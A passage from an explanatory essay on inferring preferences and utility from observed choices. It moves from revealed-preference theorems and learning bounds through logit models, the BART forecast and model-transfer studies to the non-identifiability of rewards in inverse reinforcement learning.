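The proof shows that any wrong preference eventually contradicts one of Bob's choices. Suppose Bob strictly prefers y to x, but a rival preference ranks x at least as high as y. By continuity, Bob also prefers options near y to options near x. By local strictness, the rival strictly ranks some option near x above some option near y, and by continuity it does the same for all pairs close enough to that one. The rival therefore reverses Bob's strict ranking throughout a region of pairs. Because Alice's options are dense and she offers every pair, she will eventually offer one from this region, and Bob's choice will rule out the rival. Since the class is closed, the preferences that survive must also converge to Bob's.

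### When Bob makes mistakes

If Bob sometimes takes the glass he likes less, Alice's class may contain no preference that fits all his choices. Chambers and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which Alice draws the options at random, independently and always from the same distribution. Bob can make mistakes, more often on some pairs than on others, as long as he is always more likely to take the option he prefers. Alice then picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices. This method is called the Kemeny-minimising estimator, after a measure of the distance between two rankings.

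Suppose Bob follows his preference 70% of the time, and a rival preference disagrees with his on a tenth of the pairs Alice might draw. His true preference will match about 70% of his choices and the rival about 66%. After 100 choices, only about ten will be from pairs on which the two preferences disagree, so the rival could match more of his choices by luck. After 10,000 choices, about 1,000 will be from such pairs, and the rival has almost no chance of matching more.

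The estimate converges to Bob's preference, with probability approaching 1, if his preference is in a closed class of the same kind and Alice's sampling meets two conditions. Her sampling distribution must have full support, meaning she has a nonzero chance of drawing from every region of the set of options. She must also have zero probability of drawing a pair between which Bob is exactly indifferent. She doesn't need to know the distribution or his error rates.

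### Recovering the utility numbers

In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues support their warning about uniqueness with an example in which Alice identifies Bob's preference exactly but still fails to recover his utility function.

Suppose Bob maximises expected utility, and his utilities for the canteen dishes are 4 for curry, 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 1 for a sandwich. After observing k choices, Alice's estimates are these numbers divided by k, plus 10. After one choice, her estimates are 14, 13, 12 and 11. After 1,000 choices, they are 10.004, 10.003, 10.002 and 10.001. Each set only rescales and shifts the true utilities, so it correctly predicts every choice among lotteries over the dishes. But all four estimates converge to 10 as k grows, and a function that gives every dish 10 represents indifference among them.

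Chambers and colleagues call their own version of this example trivial, and no sensible analyst would rescale the numbers this way on purpose. The rescaling does not make predictions worse at any finite stage, but it can mislead someone who interprets the numbers directly, for instance by treating a difference of 0.001 as negligible. Fixing the overall size of the list of utilities, such as the sum of their squares, does not prevent this, because the example can be adapted to meet that condition too.

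One solution is to use options that pay money and to assume that Bob prefers more of it. If the payments range from £0 to £100, Alice knows in advance that £100 is better than £0, so she can set their utilities at 1 and 0. The utility of any payment in between is then the chance of £100, with £0 otherwise, that Bob values equally. If he is indifferent between £50 for certain and a 70% chance of £100, the utility of £50 is 0.7. As Alice's fitted preferences converge to Bob's, her estimates of these probabilities, and therefore of his utilities, converge too. When the payments depend on uncertain events, she can also recover his beliefs about how likely the events are.

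This works because everyone can agree which of two sums of money is better. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an early version of the preference paper, points out that we can't assume the same agreement about places at different schools, because families rank them differently.

### How many choices are enough

Convergence theorems show that the error will eventually disappear, but Alice may want to know how many choices she needs. Learning theory gives guarantees such as a 95% chance that a preference fitted to at least N choices will get no more than 5% of new choices wrong. Computer scientists call this "probably approximately correct" learning.

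Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, apply it to models of choice. The number N depends on how flexible the model is, which they measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of questions for which the model can fit every possible pattern of answers. If the model assumes that Bob prefers the glass closer to his ideal amount of sugar, its VC dimension is 1. His choice between two glasses shows only whether his ideal is above or below their midpoint. If two questions have midpoints at 30 and 60 grams, he can't answer as if his ideal were both below 30 and above 60, so the model can't fit every pattern of answers.

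Alice can get such a guarantee if and only if the VC dimension is finite. If she wants an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of choices she needs grows in proportion to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Basu and Echenique compare three models of choice among bets whose payoffs depend on which of several states of the world occurs. All three assume the chooser is neutral towards risk.

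| Model | How the chooser treats uncertainty | VC dimension with 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One probability for each state | 10 |
| Choquet expected utility | Weights on events that need not add up like probabilities | At least 252 |
| Max–min expected utility | Several sets of probabilities, judging each bet by the worst | Infinite |

With 20 states, the VC dimension rises to 20 for expected utility and to more than 180,000 for Choquet expected utility. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) finds that models in which people discount future payments have a VC dimension that differs from the number of periods by at most one. For consumer purchases, Kübler and colleagues report a 2006 result by Beigman and Vohra that the set of all demand functions is too rich to learn in this sense, but becomes learnable with a limit on abrupt changes like the one Mas-Colell used.

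The Kemeny-minimising estimator converges even when the VC dimension is infinite, but in that case Alice can't name a number of choices that would be enough for every Bob she might meet.

Even with a finite VC dimension, recovering utility numbers can take a lot of data. For bundles of goods and utility functions of limited steepness, Chambers and colleagues give an error bound that shrinks very slowly as choices are added when there are many goods. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many choices with two goods and about 1,000 times as many with five.

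All these prediction guarantees cover only new choices drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. Basu and Echenique define the error as the probability of a wrong prediction on a new question drawn the same way as the recorded ones. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, assume that each day's prices and budget come from one unknown distribution. The guarantees for AI reward models in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) have the same restriction.

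A small error rate on the old distribution of questions can become a large one on a new distribution. Suppose 1% of the questions in the record involve lemonade with more than 100 grams of sugar. A fitted preference could get all of those wrong and still correctly predict the answers to 99% of questions from the same distribution. If half of next year's questions involve such sweet lemonade, it could be wrong half the time. In general, if no kind of question becomes more than c times as common, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of c, which is 50 in this example. If the record contains no questions about such sweet lemonade, there is no such limit.

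### Lemonade with more than 100 grams of sugar

The convergence theorems have the same restriction. The options Alice offers must be dense in the set of possible options, or the distribution she draws them from must have full support on it, but she chooses the set. If it runs from 0 to 100 grams, she can meet every requirement without offering 101 grams, and the theorems then apply only to Bob's preferences among amounts in that range.

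Suppose she does this, Bob never makes a mistake, and he always takes the sweeter glass. She has recovered his preference over that range perfectly. She also assumes, correctly, that he has an ideal amount of sugar and takes whichever glass is closer to it. His ideal could still be 100 grams or any larger amount:

| Bob's ideal | Any two amounts up to 100 g | 90 g or 140 g | 110 g or 150 g |
|---|---|---|---|
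| 100 g | the sweeter | 90 g | 110 g |
| 120 g | the sweeter | 140 g | 110 g |
| 200 g | the sweeter | 140 g | 150 g |

A million more choices between 0 and 100 grams would not help, because all three ideals predict the same choice every time. Mistakes by Bob would not help either, since all three ideals would match the same share of his choices. If Alice drops the assumption of an ideal amount and requires only continuity and local strictness, she can predict even less. Bob's utility could rise or fall steeply just above 100 grams, so any choice between a glass with more than 100 grams and one with a different amount could go either way.

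The structural assumption that more is always better would be enough for lemonade, but it isn't enough for two goods. Suppose she has learned his preferences among all bundles with up to 5 kilos each of apples and beans, and they match the utility function a + b. Above 5 kilos, an extra kilo of apples might still add 1 to his utility, or it might add only 0.1 because he can't eat them before they rot. More is better in both cases, but in the first he would choose 8 kilos of apples and 1 of beans over 5 of apples and 3 of beans, and in the second he would make the opposite choice.

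Some models do allow Alice to sample a smaller set. Chambers and colleagues show that if Bob maximises expected utility, she can learn his preferences over all lotteries on a fixed list of prizes from a small region of them. Within that region, the chance of each prize must vary independently, except that the chances must add up to 1. But Bob's preferences about a prize that is in none of the lotteries are still undetermined, as they were for the dumplings.

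## Assumptions that carry a fitted utility function to new options

To predict a choice involving a new option, an analyst has to relate that option to ones the chooser has faced before. Most applied work relies on the same few structural assumptions to do this. Each lets the analyst calculate the utility of some new options from the utilities of old ones, and each can be wrong even when the fitted function matches every recorded choice.

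### Adding up attributes

The colleague in the canteen assumed that warmth and bulk add to the appeal of every dish in the same way. In effect, he treated the woman's utility from a dish as a sum of numbers, one for each attribute of the dish. Economists call such a utility function additively separable.

This greatly reduces what he has to learn. If meals differ in four attributes and each attribute has five levels, there are 625 possible meals, but an additive function needs only 20 numbers, one for each level of each attribute. If he can estimate these from a few dozen meals, he can calculate the utility of all the others. He still can't predict anything about a level he has never seen, such as the spiciness of a much hotter curry, or about an attribute that none of the earlier meals had.

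Additivity fails when the value of one attribute depends on another. An additive function fitted to someone who likes vinegar on her chips and likes ice cream would predict that she likes vinegar on ice cream.

The four lunches already contradict the colleague's version. Suppose he counts curry as hot and filling, soup as hot and light, the sandwich as cold and filling, and salad as cold and light. She took curry over soup, so bulk must add utility, but she also took salad over the sandwich, so bulk must reduce it. If we set ties aside, no pair of numbers for warmth and bulk fits both choices.

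He could let the effect of bulk depend on warmth, and the function could then fit any ranking of the four dishes. But dumplings are hot and filling, like curry, so the function would give both the same number and predict a tie on Friday. To separate them he needs a third attribute, and he can't tell from her choices so far which one matters to her.

### Gambles over known outcomes

Expected utility extends the analyst's predictions from outcomes to gambles over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains the condition this relies on, called independence. If someone prefers A to B, she must also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both gambles, and likewise for any other percentage.

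With this assumption, the analyst needs very little data. He can place soup and salad on a scale between the sandwich and curry, in the same way as Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Those two numbers determine the woman's choice between any two gambles over the four dishes, including gambles with probabilities that nobody has offered her. They don't determine whether she would choose a mystery box that might contain dumplings. One more comparison of the same kind would give dumplings a number, and the analyst could then calculate a number for any gamble over the five dishes.

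The best-known failure comes from two choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953:

| | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice:** A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| **Second choice:** C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A and B both contain an 89% chance of $1 million. If we replace it with an 89% chance of nothing, A becomes C and B becomes D. Under expected utility, someone prefers A to B exactly when

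0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0),

and she prefers C to D under the same condition. An analyst who sees her take A will therefore predict C. Allais claimed that many people would choose A and D, and in a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 people did.

Several theories relax independence to allow for this. In cumulative prospect theory, a person weights each outcome by a distorted version of its probability. If she gives a weight above 1% to a 1% chance of ending up with nothing when the alternative is a certain million, choosing A and D is no longer contradictory.

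The theory also fits many more patterns of behaviour, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a way to measure this flexibility. Researchers generate random patterns of valuations, fit the model to each one, and score its average error on a scale where 0 means it can fit anything and 1 means it does no better than a crude baseline. For gambles with two possible prizes, a popular version of prospect theory scored 0.28. The theory rules out more patterns when gambles have more prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence that its structure is right.

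### Payments at different times

For outcomes spread over time, the usual assumption is constant discounting. Someone values a stream of outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on at

u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …,

where δ is a number below 1 that applies to each extra year of delay. Once the analyst knows u and δ, he can predict choices at delays he has never observed.

Suppose a saver is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year, and her utility is proportional to money. Then δ is 1/1.1. She would want $259 to give up the $100 if she had to wait ten years, and $11,739 if she had to wait fifty.

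Another saver might value money t years away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its amount, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. She is also indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year, but she would accept $200 after ten years, or $600 after fifty, instead of the $100. The one-year choice fits both rules, but a bank designing a fifty-year bond would get very different forecasts from them.

The rules also give different predictions for shorter waits that start later. Both savers take $100 now over $108 in a year. If the bank delays both payments by ten years, constant discounting predicts the same choice, because the extra delay shrinks both values by the same factor. The hyperbolic saver switches to the $108, because she values it today at about $51 and the earlier payment at $50. Experimenters have often found people who, like her, are less patient about immediate payments than about later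 ones, so an analyst who has seen only choices involving immediate payment can easily overestimate how impatient people will be about later ones.

### Choice probabilities, and the red bus and the blue bus

Two commuters with the same options often travel differently, and one commuter may drive on Monday and take the bus on Tuesday. The logit model allows for this by turning utilities into probabilities. If option i has utility Vᵢ, the chance that someone chooses it is

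P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the options available. This is the formula that economists and AI researchers both arrive at for sequences of decisions, applied here to a single choice.

The ratio between the probabilities of any two options depends only on their own utilities. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes it easy to predict the effect of a new option. The analyst works out the new option's utility, adds it to the sum, and calculates every option's new share. The new option takes the same fraction of each old option's users.

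In the standard example of how this fails, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the two options have equal utility. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times. Commuters don't care about the colour, so all three options have equal utility, and the logit model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each one. This means the share who drive would fall from a half to a third. It is much more likely that half would still drive and the bus passengers would split between the two buses.

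One solution is a nested logit model, which groups similar options together. Commuters first choose between car and bus, and those who choose the bus then pick a colour. An extra parameter θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a second bus adds to the appeal of buses as a group. In this example, the buses' total share is 2^θ/(1 + 2^θ), which is a half if θ is 0, 59% if θ is 0.5, and two thirds if θ is 1, where the model reduces to the ordinary logit.

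The analyst has to estimate θ, but years of records from when the red bus was the town's only bus would not help, because the nested model gives that bus a probability of one half whatever θ is. He has to use an estimate from a town with several similar bus services, or assume a value. He also has to decide which options belong in the same nest, which is harder for a new railway than for a repainted bus.

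### A formula for the utility of money

Expected utility theory doesn't specify how much utility each sum of money has. Researchers usually choose a formula with one or two adjustable numbers, fit those numbers to people's choices, and use the fitted formula for every other sum. Two common formulas are power utility, u(x) = xᵃ, and exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−bx).

Suppose someone says that a fifty-fifty chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, is worth $45 to her. The power formula fits this answer if a is 0.868, and the exponential formula fits it if b is 0.004. Each formula then gives a value for a fifty-fifty chance of any other prize:

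| Prize | Value under power utility | Value under exponential utility |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $22.50 | $23.75 |
| $100 | $45 | $45 |
| $200 | $90 | $81 |
| $1,000 | $450 | $169 |
| $10,000 | $4,500 | $173 |

With power utility, multiplying the prize by 100 multiplies the value of the gamble by 100. With exponential utility, every sum of money has a utility below 1, so a fifty-fifty chance of any prize has a utility below 0.5. Since about $173 for certain has a utility of 0.5, the gamble can never be worth more than that, even for a prize of a billion dollars. If she can choose between $200 for certain and a coin toss for $10,000, the power formula predicts that she will toss the coin, and the exponential formula predicts that she will take the $200.

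Asking her about more small gambles would help a little. The two formulas differ by $1.25 for a $50 prize, which an analyst could detect with enough precise answers. But real answers vary by much more than this, from person to person and when the same person values a gamble twice. Even perfect data on prizes up to $100 would determine the function's shape only up to $100. A function that equals x^0.868 up to that point and then levels off would fit all of the data, just as Alice's lemonade data fitted many preferences about glasses with more than 100 grams of sugar. The bounds on demand for apples and beans were so wide outside the old budgets because they used no formula.

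Researchers can also let the data determine the curve. In a 2021 study that Liang describes, Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network to learn both the utility of money and the weighting of probabilities, instead of choosing formulas for them. Within prospect theory, the learned functions predicted held-out choices better than the usual formulas. But those choices came from the same collection of gambles as the training data, so the result doesn't show what the learned curve would predict for much larger prizes.

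### How to describe the options

All these assumptions depend on how the analyst describes the options. Describing dumplings as "hot and filling" made them equivalent to curry, and counting the blue bus as a separate option lowered the predicted share of commuters who drive. The Allais choices also conflict with expected utility only under a particular description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in the argument, each outcome is defined entirely by the change in a person's wealth. If ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain million, then "nothing" in gamble B is a different outcome from "nothing" in gamble D. Choosing A and D is consistent with expected utility if the two outcomes have separate utilities.

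An analyst can use this method to make any record of behaviour consistent with utility maximisation. Suppose a man takes soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Tuesday. No strict ranking of soup and salad fits both choices. But if the analyst treats each dish on each day as a separate option, he can fit both choices by giving a utility of 1 to the two lunches the man took and 0 to the two he left. "Soup on Wednesday" is then a new option, and the recorded choices don't determine its utility or that of any later lunch, just as they didn't for the dumplings.

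AI researchers have argued about this because some of them expect advanced AI systems to behave like utility maximisers. In an online discussion, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter objects that every program behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. If so, expecting a system to behave like a utility maximiser rules out no behaviour unless we also limit which utility functions count.

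A common reply is that we should expect utility functions to be simple. A function that scores every dish separately for each date needs new numbers for every lunch, while one that gives each of four dishes a fixed score needs only four numbers in total. An analyst who prefers the simpler function will predict that a woman who has always chosen curry over salad will do so again on Wednesday.

A preference for simpler functions helps much less with options that are really new. Power and exponential utility each have one adjustable number and follow a simple rule. Under power utility, doubling all the prizes doubles a gamble's value. Under exponential utility, adding $10 to every prize adds $10 to the gamble's value. Neither rule is obviously simpler, yet the two functions give values of $4,500 and $173 for the same gamble. Similarly, functions u and v in the canteen example differed only in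 whether dumplings scored 5 or 0, so neither was obviously simpler.

A simple habit can also explain the choices that a simple utility function fits. A commuter who has taken the bus every day for years may be minimising her travel time or following a habit. If a faster railway opens, the first explanation predicts that she will switch and the second predicts that she will keep taking the bus. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is right, because "take the bus" is at least as simple a rule as "minimise travel time".

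The commenter instead objects that human values are complicated, so a limit on complexity would exclude them. The commenter also rejects restricting utility to states of the world, because people care about whole histories and would prevent past suffering if they could. The objection about complexity is strong if the limit is strict. If the limit is only a preference for simplicity that more data can outweigh, the analyst can learn complicated values wherever he has enough observations, but he will still tend to miss an exception that matters only in situations he has never seen.

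Assuming a simple function therefore restores some predictions, but they depend on the terms the analyst uses to judge simplicity. Researchers can test whether the usual economic terms are good ones by fitting a model in one setting and checking its forecasts in another.

### Forecasting passengers for a new railway

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to test the logit model on a new option, the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART), which was still under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed commuters before they could use BART, forecast how many would use it, and checked the forecast in 1975.

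*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) reports one of these tests in detail. The model was fitted to the choices of 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. It calculated utility as a weighted sum of cost, travel time, walking time and other attributes. A minute of walking counted about 2.7 times as much against an option as a minute on the bus.

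Train could calculate most of the attributes of a BART journey from the railway's plans. But the model also had a constant for each way of travelling, which stood for everything the survey hadn't measured, such as comfort and fear of crime. Nobody had yet chosen BART, so Train had no data to estimate its constants. He assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus in these respects, and driving to BART like driving to a bus. He relied on independence of irrelevant alternatives to add the new options to the old ones.

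| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reaching the station by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% |

The model predicted that BART would carry 12.3% of the workers in total, but the actual share was 6.8%. Nearly all of the error came from overpredicting how many people would walk to the station, which only four people in the sample did.

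The forecast has a much better reputation than this. In Access Magazine (2002), McFadden recalled an official forecast that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while his team forecast 6.3% and the actual share was 6.2%. The magazine's predicted and actual shares for driving, sharing a car, bus and BART all match a second calculation in Train's paper, which left out the four people who had walked to BART and removed that option from everyone else's choices. These figures therefore seem to show how well the model did without the option it got most wrong, which Train could remove only after BART had opened.

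McFadden said that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". He explained in Access Magazine that they had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would use the buses.

The red bus problem was an obvious possible cause of the errors, because the model treated five overlapping kinds of public transport as if they were unrelated. To test this, Train fitted two models in which people first chose between driving, sharing a car and public transport. These overestimated the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original model. The assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore explained at most part of the error.

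He then checked whether people valued a minute on a train differently from a minute on a bus, and found no significant difference. The same was true for time spent waiting, changing and walking. But when he fitted the model again to choices made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was well below the one for walking to a bus. Something the survey hadn't measured discouraged people from walking to BART, and data on buses couldn't have shown how much. Train also suspected that his data made the buses look too convenient, because he had taken walking times to bus stops from a plan of the 1980 network, which had more stops.

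The forecast held up fairly well where it relied on attributes people already knew, such as minutes and fares. The most damaging assumption was that a new option resembled a particular old one in everything the model left out. The canteen colleague made the same kind of assumption, that dumplings are like curry.

It was still more accurate than the official methods. Another writer in the same issue of Access Magazine reports that BART's own planners had expected 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the actual 131,400. The writer adds that few later rail forecasts for other cities came close, even though the forecasters could have used McFadden's models.

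### Economic models and machine learning in new groups of people

A single railway is a small sample, but *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses many cases to measure how well different methods predict in a new one.

The data come from 44 groups of participants in 14 experimental economics papers. Participants saw gambles with two possible prizes and, for each gamble, stated the certain payment they would value equally. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 of these valuations, and many groups saw different gambles from one another.

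Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two machine-learning methods. The economic models were expected utility, using a power formula with one adjustable number, and cumulative prospect theory, with four. The machine-learning methods were a random forest and kernel regression. A random forest sorts gambles into small sets using yes-or-no questions, predicts one value for each set, and averages the predictions over many such sortings. Kernel regression predicts a gamble's value from the valuations of similar gambles.

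When each method was fitted and tested within the same group, the two machine-learning methods did slightly better than the two economic models. Each machine-learning method beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's error was 1.21 times the random forest's.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict the valuations of another, for every pair of groups. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group. A score of 1 means that the method predicted the second group as well as the best method fitted directly to it.

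| Method | 5th percentile of scores | 95th percentile of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The two methods were equally good on favourable pairs, but the random forest's errors were far larger on unfavourable ones. Each range is also a forecast for an unstudied group. If that group is like a random draw from the same population of groups, the range will contain its score at least 81% of the time.

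Andrews and colleagues tested whether the flexible methods had learned quirks of the first group that the second group didn't share. They used 30 groups from a single study of 30 countries, nearly all of which had valued the same 27 gambles. People in different countries gave different answers, so the methods had plenty of local quirks to learn. Yet the ranges of raw errors were indistinguishable for all the methods, and the scores for prospect theory and the random forest were closer together than before.

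The machine-learning methods predicted poorly when the gambles changed. In three of the 44 groups, every gamble had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. According to a simple rule fitted to the results, a random forest trained on one of these groups would have 5.5 times the error of prospect theory on other groups, compared with 1.4 times after training on any of the remaining 41. The forest's training data contained only one pair of prizes, so it had no basis for estimating how the size of a prize affects a gamble's value, whereas prospect theory has a formula for this.

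In an example from the paper, the only observation is that someone values a fifty-fifty chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility and a decision tree that predicts $3 for every gamble can each fit this with one adjustable number. Both also predict $3 for a second person facing the same gamble, so they make the same error. Their predictions differ for a gamble that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, which someone values at $11. Expected utility predicts a little less than $11, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the gamble pays at least $10.

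In this example, simplicity alone doesn't favor expected utility, because a rule that gives every gamble the same value is at least as simple and also fits the observation exactly. Expected utility does better because it is simple in the right terms, treating a gamble as prizes and probabilities that combine in a fixed way. In the main results, methods with fewer parameters tended to lose less when moved to a new group. But a two-parameter version of prospect theory lost less than the one-parameter version of expected utility, so the number of parameters doesn't fully determine the ranking.

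The new gambles in this study were still fairly close to the old ones, since they all involved two sums of money and a stated probability. None had a new kind of outcome. The gap between the methods narrowed when the researchers trained them on three groups instead of one, because three groups cover more kinds of gamble. Andrews and colleagues point out that data from before and after a policy change, as with BART, are unlikely to meet the assumption that the new case is a random draw from the same population as the old ones. To produce a similar range for a new railway, a forecaster would need a collection of earlier railways, with a forecast and a result for each.

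Liang, who worked on the study, cites similar evidence from policy. Gechter and colleagues found in 2019 that in new places, economic models gave better recommendations than machine-learning methods for cash payments to poor families. Liang adds that researchers need more evidence to say how widely this holds.

Analysts can combine the two approaches. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network that learns first from artificial data generated by an economic model and then from real data. In a test on the prices of financial options, this method did substantially better than either the economic model alone or a network trained only on real prices. Aguiar and Kashaev's forecaster learned from simulated shoppers in a similar way. Where real data are plentiful, they correct what the network learned from the economic model, but the prediction for an option far from any real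 observation still depends mostly on that model.

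## Reward functions that agree in one environment and differ in another

In the examples so far, the analyst couldn't predict a choice because the chooser had never faced anything like it, such as a new dish, a larger budget or an unfinished railway. When choices have consequences that unfold over time, predictions can also fail even if the analyst knows what someone does in every situation she can face and her options stay the same. If her actions start to lead to different results, or to the same results with slightly different probabilities, her past behaviour may not show what she will do next.

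### Inferring a reward from a policy

Suppose a taxi driver has just dropped off a passenger in the town centre. She can drive to the station, where she will find either a short or a long queue of taxis, or she can wait outside a hotel. Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process, which has five main parts:

- **States** are the situations she can be in, such as "free in the town centre" or "in a short queue at the station".
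- **Actions** are the things she can do in each state.
- **Dynamics** are the probabilities with which her actions lead from one state to another. They depend only on her current state and action, not on how she got there.
- **The reward function** R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each move from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′.
- **The discount factor** γ multiplies a reward once for each step she has to wait for it, as δ did for the saver's payments.

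A policy is a rule for what she does in each state, perhaps with some randomness. Its value is the discounted total reward she would receive on average by following it.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst tries to infer the driver's reward function from her policy. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed link between what she wants and what she does. Skalse and Abate study the three most common ones. In the first, she always takes an action with the highest long-run value. In the other two, she sometimes takes worse actions, and the logit formula gives the probability of each action, with βQ in place of V. Q is the action's long-run value, and β measures how reliably she picks the best action. In one of these two models, Q is calculated as if she will act perfectly from then on, while in the other it includes a bonus for varying her actions.

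In the easiest case for the analyst, he knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the behavioural model and her exact policy, though learning that policy would in practice take an unlimited number of observations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that several reward functions can fit even this much information. Two kinds of change to a reward function produce most of them.

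### Moving reward between possible next states

At the station, the driver finds a short queue half the time and a long one otherwise. Suppose her day ends once she joins a queue, so nothing later affects the choice. One reward function assigns 1 to going to the station, whichever queue she finds. Another assigns 1 + K if the queue is short and 1 − K if it is long. Both assign 0.5 to waiting at the hotel.

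The first function describes a driver who doesn't care how long the queue is, while the second describes one who may care a great deal. But the average reward from going to the station is 1 under both, so they predict the same behaviour. If she always takes the better action, she always goes to the station. If she makes mistakes and β is 1, she goes there about 62% of the time.

Now suppose the chance of a short queue falls to 49%. Under the second function, the station is worth

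0.49(1 + K) + 0.51(1 − K) = 1 − 0.02K,

which is less than the hotel's 0.5 once K exceeds 25.

| | Short queue | Long queue | Average at 50% | Average at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second function, K = 10 | 11 | −9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second function, K = 30 | 31 | −29 | 1 | 0.4 |

So a change of one percentage point is enough to make the driver with K = 30 prefer the hotel, while the driver who doesn't care about queues keeps going to the station. Even if the chance of a short queue falls only to 49.9%, the second function ranks the hotel higher when K exceeds 250, and her past behaviour sets no upper limit on K.

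Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution because it moves reward among the possible next states s′. It covers any change that leaves the average reward for each action in each state the same, including a change to the reward for an outcome that never happens. If the station has never been closed when she arrived, the analyst can give "drove to the station and found it closed" any reward, just as he could give the dumplings any utility.

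### Potential shaping

The second kind of change moves reward between earlier and later steps. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The driver gains γΦ(s′) when she enters a state and loses Φ(s′) when she leaves it one step later. Discounting multiplies that loss by γ, so the two cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains of the added terms, where s₀ is her starting state. She can't affect s₀, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and she has no reason to act differently.

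Suppose at the end of a shift she can drive straight home or stop at a café first. Her discount factor is 0.9. The second reward function in the table is derived from the first by giving the café a potential of 20 and every other state a potential of 0.

| | Straight home | Town to café | Café to home | Total via café, γ = 0.9 | Total via café, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
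| Second function | 1 | 18 | −18 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In one version she enjoys being home after a coffee, and in the other she loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the café route is worth 1.8 in both, so she takes it. If an engineer then uses the inferred reward in an automated taxi with a discount factor of 0.95, the café route is still better under the first function, but driving straight home is better under the second. The later loss of 18 now counts for 17.1 instead of 16.2, which reduces the value of the café route to 0.9, less than that of driving straight home.

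Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the best policies whatever the dynamics are. It can change those policies, however, when the discount factor changes. Redistribution can change the best action when the dynamics change, but not when only the discount factor does, because the average reward for each action then stays the same.

### What behaviour reveals about the original environment

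For the two models with mistakes, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. Neither change affects how policies compare in the original environment, so the analyst can recover the driver's complete ranking of policies there, including policies she would never follow. Any reward function that fits is therefore good enough for giving her advice or building a machine to do the same job in the same town.

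The analyst learns less from a driver who never makes mistakes. Her policy shows which action is best in each state but not by how much, so the station might be worth 0.5 more than the hotel or 500 more. He can still recover her best policies if he knows every action that is tied for best, not just the one she takes. But except in the simplest environment, with one state and two actions, he can't always tell how she would rank the other policies. A driver who makes mistakes reveals more because how often she makes each mistake depends on how much worse it is than the best action.

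A better algorithm couldn't recover the missing information about K. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a quantity leaves an ambiguity unresolved, anything computed from that quantity does too. Even if the analyst learned the exact long-run value of every action in every state, he couldn't tell whether she cares about queues, because redistribution leaves all of these values unchanged.

### How far apart the remaining rewards can be

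The ordinary distance between two reward functions, each treated as a list of numbers, is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves a list a long way without changing any decision, while a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative even though the two lead to opposite behaviour.

Skalse and Abate avoid this by standardising the rewards first. Their measure has three steps:

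1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one, by the sum of its squared numbers, that potential shaping and redistribution can produce from it.
2. Divide each function by its length (the square root of that sum), so that all of them have length 1. A function that is zero after the first step stays at zero, because it ranks all policies equally.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the results.

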